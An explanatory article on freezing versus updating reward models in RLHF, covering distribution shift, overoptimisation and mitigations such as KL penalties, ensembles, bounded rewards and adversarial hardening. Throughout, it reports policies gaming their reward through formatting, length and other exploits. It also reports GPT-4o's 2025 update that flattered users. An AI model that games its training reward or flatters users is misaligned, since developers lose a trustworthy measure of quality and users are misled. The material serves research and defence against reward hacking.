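# Updating reward models during training versus keeping them frozen

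## What does it mean to freeze or update a reward model?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model during training. Companies that build AI chatbots use reward models because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as clarity and tact, cannot be measured with a formula. People can pick the better of two answers, but they cannot read the hundreds of thousands of answers that a single training run produces, so the reward model learns from a limited set of human comparisons and then scores answers itself. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

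As the model in training, called the policy, changes its answers, the reward model has to score text that looks less and less like the text it was trained on. Developers can freeze the reward model, leaving it unchanged while the policy trains, or update it along the way. Freezing gives the policy time to find the reward model's flaws. Updating can repair those flaws, but it can also introduce new ones, and developers can no longer track progress on a constant scale.

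### The training loop

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning comes next and repeats three steps, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt. Reward signals rate each response. An update then makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely, and the updated policy writes the next batch.

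In a small academic experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, 2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on 64 prompts per step, generating eight responses to each. Their training algorithm compares each response's score with the average of the other seven, so a response becomes more likely only if it scores above that average. The reward model had learned from 3,000 pairs of responses, and it scored 307,200 responses over 600 steps. Distribution shift is the growing difference between the responses a reward model learned from and those it now scores.

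Standard RLHF holds four models in memory at once, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). These are the policy, the reward model, a reference model, which is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and a value model, which estimates how much reward a response will earn. Training usually updates the policy and the value model and leaves the reward model and the reference model frozen. Updating the reward model as well means training a third model and finding new data to train it on.

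### From comparisons to scores

Human raters supply comparisons, but the training loop needs numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. To train the reward model, developers adjust its weights (parameters) so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points below.

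The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves each probability unchanged. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this kind of training therefore does not determine absolute scores. A score of 7 means nothing on its own, and a 7 from last month's reward model may not mean the same as a 7 from this month's.

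Raters also disagree and make mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) represents this with a noise parameter that divides the score difference. For a score difference of 2, raising the parameter from 1 to 2 lowers agreement from 88% to 73%.

### The KL penalty

Most RLHF training also charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. The quantity to maximise is

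average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where β sets the price of moving. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. To estimate it, one takes responses that the policy writes, divides the probability of each under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the natural logarithms of those ratios. Formulas in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, help to give the unit a size: sampling 1,000 responses from the reference model and keeping the highest-scoring one amounts to a move of about 6 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 amounts to about 10.

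The policy that maximises this quantity gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β). At β = 0.5, a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of a response by about 7.4. This target policy stays the same for the whole run unless the reward model is updated. Training does not necessarily reach the target. In the experiment on reward-model edits, Wang and colleagues found that the policy's shift after a change in reward levelled off at roughly half of what the formula implies.

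### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking means earning high reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task well. Policies often do this with formatting. After 600 steps, the policies trained by Wang and colleagues wrote responses with about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers each. Deleting only that formatting lowered the training reward model's score by almost half a standard deviation. Two stronger reward models scored the same responses about 0.7 standard deviations lower than the training reward model did.

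If training goes on long enough, the policy can get worse. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains how this differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but poorly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on fresh prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

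Detecting this requires measuring true quality at many points in training, and collecting that many human ratings costs too much. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained the policy against a small model only and scored its output with both models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score the policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

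A gold reward model has blind spots of its own, so these experiments measure how one model's score diverges from another's, but they are repeatable. Aouad and colleagues ran a newer version with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and also varied the amount of preference data. The gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of whichever was smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More data therefore allows more optimisation, but by their formula, doubling the comparisons supports only about 0.7 nats more. They selected or reweighted sampled responses, which is simpler than a full reinforcement learning run.

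### Verifiers, process reward models and rubrics

Some tasks need no model of human taste. A verifier is a rule, program or model that checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution or by running tests on a piece of code. Liu and colleagues point out two limits. Rule-based verifiers need problems with an accessible right answer, and many give a verdict only at the end, which does little to show where a long chain of reasoning went wrong. (The term is loose in the literature, where "verifier model" can also mean a learned reward model.)

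A process reward model addresses the second limit by scoring each step of a solution given the steps before it, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the complete response. Step scores are finer but noisier, and Liu and colleagues report cases in which process reward models did worse than outcome scores in reinforcement learning and led to severe reward hacking.

Rubrics extend checking to open-ended work. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, and a judge, usually another language model, decides which of them a response meets. A rubric for a question about chest pain might award five points for advising the reader to call an ambulance and two for listing warning signs, and deduct three for an invented drug dose. A response that does all three earns four points. Explicit criteria do not eliminate reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*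 (2026), policies trained with weak judges kept gaining reward while their scores from a panel of three stronger judges levelled off. The paper distinguishes judge failures, where the judge wrongly credits a response, from rubric failures, where the rubric omits something that matters.

### What can change

Because the reward has this many parts, "updating the reward" can mean different things. The most direct is to retrain the reward model, which changes its weights. Retraining usually uses new preference data, though new labels on old data are enough. Wang and colleagues trained nine reward models on the same 5,997 pairs and changed only the labels. On held-out prompts, four of the models gave headers and bold text 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations more reward than a control version did, and four gave them about 0.7 to 0.8 less.

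Whether a change to the reward model affects the policy depends on how it reorders the responses the policy currently writes. A new reward model that adds the same amount to every response to a prompt does not affect training. If the new scores favour responses with more headers, the policy will learn to write more of them. Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to forecast, before training, how much formatting and length would shift after 200 steps, and their forecasts accounted for 82% of the change. That figure covers six of the eight edited reward models and excludes the other two, which made response length run out of control.

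Developers can also leave every model weight unchanged and rewrite the rubric. *RuACT* (2026) sorts earlier work of this kind into methods that reweight or schedule the criteria, methods that change how the judge's verdicts become rewards, and methods that revise the criteria as the policy improves. *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight towards groups of criteria that the policy fails more often and clarifies ambiguous wording while trying to preserve its meaning. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps one set of criteria fixed and revises a second set. The fixed set serves as an anchor, meaning information about good and bad responses that neither the policy nor the scorer can alter.

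Changes to a judge model's prompt are easier to overlook than changes to its weights or rubric. The prompt defines what the judge scores and how the material is laid out, and *Reward Engine* (2026) cites findings that such judges are sensitive to position and presentation. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of two answers may therefore change the reward even if the weights and rubric stay the same.

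Finally, most commercial training combines several signals, and the balance between them matters. Adding a signal can weaken a reward model's influence on the policy even if the reward model itself doesn't change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later judged that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check.

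### How often it changes

Each of these parts can change on its own schedule. In the simplest case, the scorer stays fixed for the whole run, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A refresh replaces the reward model with a retrained version between stretches of policy training. When new preferences are collected before each refresh, the procedure is called iterated RLHF. *MetaRubric* uses a similar schedule for written criteria, keeping the rubric fixed during each stage of policy updates and revising it only after the stage ends.

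Updating the reward model more often keeps it closer to the policy. Developers may update it every few steps, or they may use co-training, which means updating it at every step or nearly every step. In *AMARIS*, a revision prompt uses a report on the current batch of responses to set rubric weights for the next step. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K2, describes a critic that scores open-ended tasks against rubrics. The company says it updates the critic continuously during training, using the policy's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers. This design mixes two schedules, since the critic keeps changing while the rules for checking answers can stay fixed.

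Anyone who calls a reward model "frozen" therefore needs to specify for how long. *Reward Engine* tests a reward against counterexamples, repairs it, and then freezes it only while it is in use. The same applies to commercial products over longer periods. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training (the stages of training that follow text prediction). After withdrawing the April 2025 version, the company announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was revising how it collected feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Even if each run used a frozen reward model, the reward behind the product changed from one release to the next.

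After a reward model is updated, a policy's score may rise because the policy has improved or because the new reward model gives higher scores to the same outputs. To distinguish these causes, Wang and colleagues continued to score samples from all 54 runs with their original reward model, even after they had stopped training against it and switched to edited ones. Every policy therefore had at least one measurement on the same scale.

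## Why does a frozen reward model become unreliable?

Distribution shift can make a frozen reward model push the policy in the wrong direction, because the scoring rule that best fits early responses can differ from the one that best fits later ones. Collecting more examples of the old kind may not fix this. (Frozen criteria can also stop being useful because every response comes to meet them, which is a separate problem.)

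### The distribution-shift argument

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) derives this from the fact that developers fit the reward model's weights, θ, to comparisons of the starting policy's responses. L₁(θ) is the average Bradley-Terry penalty on those responses, and Lᵢ(θ) is the average penalty on responses from the policy at a later step i.

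With unlimited comparisons, training would find θ°, the weights that minimise L₁. At step i, however, the reward model scores responses from the current policy, so the best weights for the job are θ*, which minimise Lᵢ. By the definition of a minimum,

Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

The two sides are equal at the first update because the current policy is still the starting policy. After that, θ° is generally the worse choice, but every policy update relies on it. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited preference data and unlimited training.

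The argument holds only if no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human judgement exactly, in which case statisticians call the model misspecified. If some setting did, it would minimise the penalty on any set of responses, whether from early or late in training. Because a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, unlimited data from the starting policy would be enough to find that setting, and the reward model could safely stay frozen.

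It is reasonable to assume that a reward model is misspecified for human preferences, because a single score per response cannot represent a group of raters when most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly treats reward hacking as a case of making decisions with a misspecified model.

### A worked example

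Suppose only the length of a response matters, and let x be its length in hundreds of words. The true reward is −(x − 2)², so people like 200 words best. The starting policy's response lengths are spread symmetrically around x = 1. The reward model is linear, with score a·x, so it can represent "longer is better" or "shorter is better" but not "about 200 words is best".

For two responses of lengths x and y, the true rewards differ by (x − y)(4 − x − y), while the model's scores differ by a(x − y). If responses centre on m, then x + y averages 2m, and the slope that fits the differences best by least squares is

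a = 4 − 2m = 2(2 − m)

At the start, m is 1 and the slope is 2. The positive slope is correct because longer responses are better near 100 words. Training the policy on the frozen score then lengthens its responses by 50 words each round.

| Round | Centre of responses (x) | True reward at the centre | Frozen model's score | Slope if refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 3 | 1 |
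| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 | −2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | −2.25 | 7 | −3 |
| 6 | 4 | −4 | 8 | −4 |

The frozen score rises by one point every round, but true reward peaks in round 2, returns to its starting value in round 4 and keeps falling. A developer who saw only the frozen score could not tell which rounds helped and which did damage.

A reward model refitted in round 4, when responses centre on x = 3, has a slope of −2 and pushes the policy back towards shorter responses. The refitted line is no better than the old one as a description of the whole curve. It only has to be right about which direction is better near the responses that the policy currently writes. (A Bradley-Terry fit would change the size of these slopes but not their signs.)

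Real reward models learn similar shortcuts. Gao and colleagues gave answer length as an example and reported that optimised policies in other experiments had written very long answers, even where people would prefer a short one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### Misspecification and scarce data

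A reward model can also be wrong because it was trained on too few comparisons. In the example, a small, noisy sample might produce a slope of 1.6 or 2.3 instead of 2. More comparisons around x = 1 would bring the estimate closer to 2, but never to −2, the correct slope at x = 3.

If the reward model can represent a parabola, it is no longer misspecified, and enough comparisons around x = 1 would recover the whole curve, including the peak that the starting policy rarely reaches. With too few comparisons, the model might get the slope at x = 1 right but underestimate the curvature by a fifth. Its peak would then be at x = 2.25, where the true reward is about −0.06. The policy would go slightly past the true peak, and more comparisons around x = 1 would reduce the error.

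Ackermann and colleagues make the same separation mathematically. They prove that the error from scarce data shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows. But their upper bound on the error from keeping the original fit includes two other terms, which measure how the penalty changes when the same weights are applied to later responses instead of early ones. More data may not shrink these terms. The bound therefore allows for a lasting gap but doesn't prove that every run has one, and the paper says only that the gap "may be nonzero".

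The paper also includes a toy experiment in which the gap does appear. The policy chooses points on a plane, and the true reward is a surface with many peaks. The reward model is a neural network with a single hidden layer of four units, far too small to represent that surface. It ranks pairs of points from the starting policy accurately, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy moves, and the true reward rises and then falls. (The researchers go on to refit the reward model by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses.)

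The two kinds of error are harder to separate for large language models. A reward model with billions of weights can represent very complicated judgements, so misspecification may matter less than it does in a toy example. But a limited set of comparisons does little to constrain its scores for unfamiliar responses, and the resulting errors can look much like misspecification during training.

Scarce data alone can also take a very large number of extra comparisons to fix. Aouad and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which the quality of one response carries no information about the quality of any other, so a policy gains nothing, on average, by moving to responses that no rater has compared. In this case, the theoretical ceiling on the gain rises with more comparisons as slowly as the gains they measured. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested with real reward models,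 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. This case is pessimistic because real reward models do generalise from one response to another.

### Low training error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. Lukas Fluri and colleagues showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Ackermann and colleagues summarise the result as showing that regret can still be large once the distribution shifts.

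Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and a frozen reward model scores every response correctly except one worthless kind, which it scores 1 instead of 0. If the starting policy writes that kind once in 10,000 responses, the reward model's mean squared error is 0.0001, and a test on a thousand responses would probably miss the flaw. If the policy ends up writing only that kind, the reward model's average score will be 1 while the average true reward will be 0.

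Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far such an error can grow:

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution)

Both averages are over the current policy's responses. C, the coverage coefficient, measures how poorly the reward model's training data covers those responses. It is based on the ratio of each response's probability under the current policy to its probability in the training data. C is the square root of the average squared ratio, with the average taken over the training data. It is 1 if the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy favours responses that were rare in the data.

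In the case above, the ratio is 10,000 for the worthless responses and zero for all others, so C is 100. The square root of the training error is 0.01. Multiplying the two gives 1, exactly the reward model's error by the end. The policy has moved about 9.2 nats from its starting point, slightly less than picking the best of 60,000 samples would move it.

Tang and colleagues separate this reward-shift error from two others. Sampling error comes from measuring a policy on a limited number of prompts and responses. The other error comes from clipping, in which developers commonly cap extreme values in the KL penalty to keep training stable. Testing on more prompts reduces the sampling error but not the reward-shift error, so a larger evaluation with the same faulty reward model is more precise but still measures the wrong quantity.

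C can also grow because the prompts change. Tang and colleagues bound C by the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy, so a reward model trained on everyday questions may become unreliable on legal questions even if the policy hasn't changed. More preference labels can reduce the training error, though misspecification limits how far, and labels on responses closer to the current policy's reduce C.

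The bound explains why shift is dangerous, but it is little help in predicting when a particular run will fail. It depends on the error relative to people's true reward, which pairwise comparisons do not directly reveal. It also quickly becomes uninformative as C grows. If the root of the training error is 0.1, a C of 10 gives a limit of 1, which is already the largest possible error on this scale.

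### What experiments measured

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall of the gold score in their 2022 experiments, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- picking the best of n samples: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the gain fades and reverses. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it falls back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

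Random noise in the reward model cannot easily explain a fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues worked through a case in which the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise. Choosing higher-scoring responses then selects partly for noise, but it still raises true quality on average. For quality to fall, the relationship between score and quality has to shift as the policy changes. The researchers therefore attributed most of the decline, and most of β, to responses leaving the reward model's training distribution. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test it directly.

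The other results fit that explanation. With the policy and the amount of data held constant, larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training reward models on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

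Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 family and reward models that output a single number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that write out a verdict on which of two stories is better. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to train policies. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. (The two kinds also differed in how the researchers had trained them.)

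On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered immediately did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. Further training also raised one reasoning judge's accuracy on the fixed set from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version trained a worse policy.

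Some policies also declined in the way Gao and colleagues had described. One policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and ended at 501, slightly below the 542 of a policy trained by the same model without any judge training. (These are Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess.)

Other results complicate Gao and colleagues' 2022 findings. Under reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. This does not strictly conflict with the 2022 findings, because Gao and colleagues measured distance in KL divergence instead of steps. In a separate test with a judge that answered immediately, loosening the penalty on moving away from the reference model generally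 improved the gold rating, so moving further was still worthwhile at that stage of training.

The gold ratings may also be unreliable. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training began with the same line. The gold model had learned from human-written stories on Reddit, so it too was scoring text unlike its training data. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare policies from two settings, those trained by the immediate-answer judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm an advantage.

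Distribution shift plausibly explains why accuracy on a fixed test predicts so little. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that standard benchmarks measure accuracy on responses from other sources, not from the current policy.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared reward models trained on responses from different language models. Each reward model improved on validation data like its training data, but those trained on responses from a model other than the policy did not improve performance on the final task. This held whether the other model was weaker or stronger than the policy, so the quality of the examples cannot be the whole explanation. The paper tentatively suggests that these reward models failed to generalise to the policy's own responses.

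### When shift does no harm

A frozen reward model does not necessarily fail within a given run. In the worked example, the policy performs better than it did at the start until it reaches x = 3, and a developer who stopped at x = 2 would get the best possible result from a badly misspecified reward model. A reward model that ranks unfamiliar responses correctly can stay frozen even longer.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report a case of this kind in mathematics. They froze a value model that had learned to predict whether a solution would be correct, then used it as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy, with no KL penalty. The value model's ability to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones did not decline significantly over 310 steps in any of the stable runs. After 300 steps the policy averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for a policy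 trained with a real answer checker and 40.0% for the starting policy.

The conditions were favourable for a frozen value model. It had learned from roughly 560,000 checked solutions, many of them written by earlier versions of the same policy. Its training had also continued for 100 steps past the version of the policy that the researchers started from, so it had already learned from some solutions like those the policy would go on to produce. The policy then improved by only about one percentage point, so it may not have changed much.

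The same value model failed when Li and colleagues used its raw score as the reward. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, it scored longer ones lower, and the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. This bias existed before the policy changed, so the change did not cause it, but training amplified it. The researchers prevented this by correcting the score for length and converting it to pass or fail, so that shortening a solution that already passed could not increase its reward.

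Another run corrected for length but kept the continuous score. Accuracy on a competition test peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of the policy trained with the answer checker, and then declined. The value model's ranking ability got significantly worse only in this run, where the policy had almost stopped finishing its solutions.

A much larger reward model may also generalise better. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a 26-billion-parameter judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled responses from other models and then froze it. The gap between its estimates and the truth stayed stable over 100 training steps. The policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained with the answer key.

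The judge was less reliable when the researchers trained only on problems that the starting policy usually failed. On average, it gave the policy's answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, though less than one trained with the answer key. That difference was not statistically significant. The change in prompts seems to have mattered more than any change in the policy, a possibility that Tang and colleagues account for with a separate factor.

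Both studies covered short runs on mathematics problems, where every answer is either right or wrong. They provide little evidence about whether a frozen model of human taste would stay reliable over a longer run.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested freezing a reward model after an initial training phase while the policy kept learning from it in small simulated environments. This worked where the reward model already captured the true reward, but failed in an environment called Absent Supervisor, where the policy hacked the reward and collapsed. Continuing to update the reward model would not have helped in these experiments, because it would have learned from the same exploitable reward that the researchers were trying to protect the policy from.

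## How far can a frozen reward model be protected?

Freezing has enough practical advantages that it makes sense to try protecting a fixed reward model before replacing it. Most protections delay overoptimisation instead of preventing it, and some work only if developers have an independent measure of quality.

### The case for a fixed target

A frozen reward model scores every response on the same scale, so developers can compare scores from the start and end of training. This helped Gao and colleagues forecast the results of best-of-n sampling. They chose their formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. To compare different reward models, they first had to shift each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. A reward model that changed during training would need a similar correction after every update, and shifting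 the scores would not correct for a change in how it ranked responses.

Freezing also makes experiments repeatable. If a developer reruns training with a different learning rate and the same reward model, any difference in the outcome comes from the learning rate or from chance. If the reward model learns from the policy's responses, each run produces a different reward model, and it is harder to separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of the changed reward model.

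Developers can also inspect a frozen reward model before training begins, and their findings hold for the whole run. A reward model that keeps changing is harder to audit. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found serious flaws in three leading reward models this way. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

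### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to responses that the reward model can score accurately. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that although the penalty narrows the range of responses the policy searches, the policy still searches that range with a flawed reward.

The penalty is weakest against flaws that the reference model triggers fairly often. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of response 10% of the time, and the reward model overrates that kind by one point but scores everything else equally. With β at 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward writes the overrated kind more than 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, that falls to about 23%, but the stronger penalty limits a real one-point improvement just as much.

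*ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning, reports both problems. With β at 0.1, training improved briefly and then became unstable. With β at 1, the penalty discouraged all changes to the policy alike.

The choice of reference policy for the penalty also matters. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) measured the penalty from the policy that had produced the reward model's latest training data, rather than from the original policy, to keep training where the reward model's scores should be most reliable.

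In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient, which measures how sharply the average reward changes when the policy's weights change. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks in reward. For example, a wrong answer with one particular layout might score highly while almost identical answers do not.

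In one run, a policy with 500 million parameters was trained on mathematics with rewards from a larger judge model that was given the correct answers. The gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge's errors and the policy's true performance collapsed. The new penalty prevented the collapse. But the theory behind the penalty covers only narrow peaks in the reward, so a policy could still drift into a broad region of overrated responses.

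Early stopping needs no change to the reward, but someone has to notice when quality peaks, which the reward model's own score cannot show.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models trained from different random seeds or on different parts of the data. Developers can then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

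Suppose three reward models each give an ordinary response a 2, but give a strange response 7, 1 and 1. The strange response wins if we average the scores (3 against 2) and loses if we take the lowest (1 against 2). If all three models make the same mistake and give it a 7, it wins under both rules.

Researchers tested many versions of this idea in 2023 and 2024. Bukharin and colleagues report that these tests showed ensembles can slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. Their own measurements suggest one reason. Disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among responses that an attacker had written to exploit one of the models. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning about extreme responses, but penalising it throughout training mostly adds noise.

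Reward models also share blind spots in practice. When Choudhury trained several reward models on separate parts of the data, all their scores kept rising during reward hacking, so the ensemble failed to detect it.

Running several reward models also takes more memory. A method called WARM needs less because it averages the weights of several reward models into one.

### Bounded rewards

Developers can also change how the policy benefits from a high score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward (PAR):

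reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's response, and r_ref is its score for a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the policy's response to the reference.

A response that scores the same as the reference response gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98, but the next 4 points add less than 0.02. The policy therefore gains a lot by beating the reference but almost nothing by pushing its score much higher. In the researchers' experiments, ordinary training and several other methods began to show reward hacking once the score passed about 6.

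The test of PAR used a policy with 2 billion parameters. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained policy's responses with those of the starting policy. The table gives the trained policy's win rates, adjusted for response length.

| Method | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping to a range around the running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
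| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

All five methods performed about equally well at their best checkpoints. Stopping at the right moment would have made PAR unnecessary, but Fu and colleagues found that moment by having DeepSeek-V3 evaluate the policy throughout training. PAR helps by giving developers much longer to stop. It also kept its high win rate through a second pass, unlike WARM and rescaling.

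Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running average, so they rise as the policy's scores rise. PAR's upper limit is fixed, but PAR does not change how the reward model ranks responses to a prompt, so an exploit that scores higher than an honest response still earns more reward. The researchers accept that long enough training would lead to reward hacking anyway.

Some of PAR's benefit may also depend on the training algorithm. PAR prevents very large rewards, which makes the value model easier to train. In tests with an algorithm that has no value model, reward hacking did not appear even without PAR, and adding PAR helped only slightly.

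### More and broader data

Training a reward model on more comparisons makes it harder to exploit, but only if the comparisons are new. Gao and colleagues found that training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while training once on four times as much data improved it substantially.

Choudhury studied the same question with agents playing ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Choudhury trained process reward models on rollouts (records of complete attempts at a task) to estimate each action's chance of leading to success. With a reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the score the reward model gave the agent kept rising.

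Choudhury also trained process reward models on 70,000 rollouts to test whether too little data was causing the reward hacking. But the paper plots reward against success only for the 10,000-rollout model, so it does not show how much the extra data delayed or reduced the hacking.

Another of Choudhury's experiments indirectly supports using more data. With 10,000 rollouts, one policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then blended in estimates based on 70,000 rollouts from an older policy, and the success rate climbed steadily to 82%. Because the added estimates came from a different policy, the improvement may not be due to quantity alone.

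Broader training data can also help. One method adds comparisons between a response to the prompt and a response to a different prompt, which trains the reward model to penalise irrelevant answers. Bukharin and colleagues found this method to be a strong baseline.

A reward model trained on accurate labels can still be exploited. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without human labels or answer keys. It learned from the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step of a solution. Policies sometimes exploited it, but less often and less severely than they exploited a model trained on true labels.

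### Hardening before training

Developers can train an attacker to find a reward model's flaws before the policy does. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. In tests on the three leading reward models, human raters judged the attacker's response worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the target.

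To harden a reward model, the researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary response and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained with the hardened reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps. In a separate test with a gold reward model, their best performance rose only slightly. Accuracy on a standard benchmark went from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed most of the benefit.

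This method cannot find flaws that both reward models share. Using far more than 1,000 attacks also made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

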